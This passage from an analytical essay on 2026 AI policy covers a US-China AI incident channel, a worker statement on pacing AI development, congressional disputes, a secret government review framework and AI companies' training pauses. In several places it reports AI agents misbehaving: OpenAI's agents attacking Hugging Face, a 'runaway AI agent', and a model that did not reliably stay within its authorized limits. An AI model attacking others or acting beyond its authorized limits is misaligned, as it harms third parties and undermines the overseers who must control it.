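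The two positions are compatible. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline to keep a misunderstanding from starting a nuclear war, but they went on building missiles for decades. A channel for AI incidents could likewise help each side avoid mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, without either side slowing the training of its models.

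A security frame can therefore lead to limited restraint. Governments set up emergency channels only for technologies they consider dangerous, and this one makes sense only if both sides fear accidents as well as each other. Regular talks might slowly build the mutual confidence that Katzke and Futerman's model requires, but a message about an accident doesn't prove that either side has stopped racing. Proving that would require a way to check each other's data centers, and neither country announced one.

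Trade may explain the agreement better than security does. The leaders were also negotiating over tariffs, and a dialogue on AI is easy to announce at a summit because it commits neither side to much. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may also explain it, since a government could want a channel for talks after that, however its officials spoke about AI. Trump and Xi made the decision, and the public saw two official accounts that didn't quite match.

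### How far debate widened

While the government kept the testing framework private, people outside it argued about AI more openly than before. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request was modest, because it sought the ability to slow down without specifying when to do so. It is hard to dismiss as ignorance or envy, because the signatories worked for companies that were competing to go faster.

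In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A colleague who stayed at the company agreed publicly. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On October 5 the New York City Council held a hearing with witnesses from the AI companies and people who had recently left them. A city has little power over how AI models are trained, but it can ask questions in public, including several that the White House had refused to answer.

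Elections widened the debate further. Lau and colleagues cite a November NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two subjects, it would have counted people whose only complaint was that a data center was raising their electricity bill. Those people are taking part in normal politics, where voters weigh AI against household costs. This is encouraging for anyone who feared that talk of national survival would crowd out everything else.

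Congress soon returned to normal politics. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer. These disputes could delay legislation for months.

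The AI companies also slowed some of their own work. On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and on August 31 Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI halted more training in September after further incidents. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on November 30 the leaders of both companies cited such pauses while calling for tighter regulation.

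These pauses are good evidence that racing isn't inevitable, because the companies gave up time while the president was insisting on speed. They are weaker evidence that public debate influenced the companies. Executives made the decisions in private, mostly after their own systems had misbehaved, and can reverse them the same way. Their support for regulation may be sincere, but rules would also bind competitors who hadn't paused.

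OpenAI has been more open about the Hugging Face attack than the government has been about how it reviews AI models. Outsiders can read in detail how the company's safeguards failed, but they cannot read the seven pages that describe the government's review process. Within about six weeks of the attack, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis based on roughly 1,300 records of what the agents had done. OpenAI chose the investigators and had been slow to disclose other incidents, so these voluntary reports are no substitute for a duty to report.

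Officials haven't treated every AI discovery as an emergency. CNA reports that on December 3, members of Trump's task force and several AI companies repeated the government's view that recent AI findings in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". This reassurance is the opposite of a securitizing move, though it also relies on the public trusting an official judgment.

The new Congress could reopen the dispute over the framework in January. The exemptions the government used against Protect Democracy apply to requests from the public and don't allow it to withhold records from Congress. A committee chair could request the document and subpoena it if necessary. The White House might still claim executive privilege, but it would have to justify the secrecy to legislators who can cut its budget.
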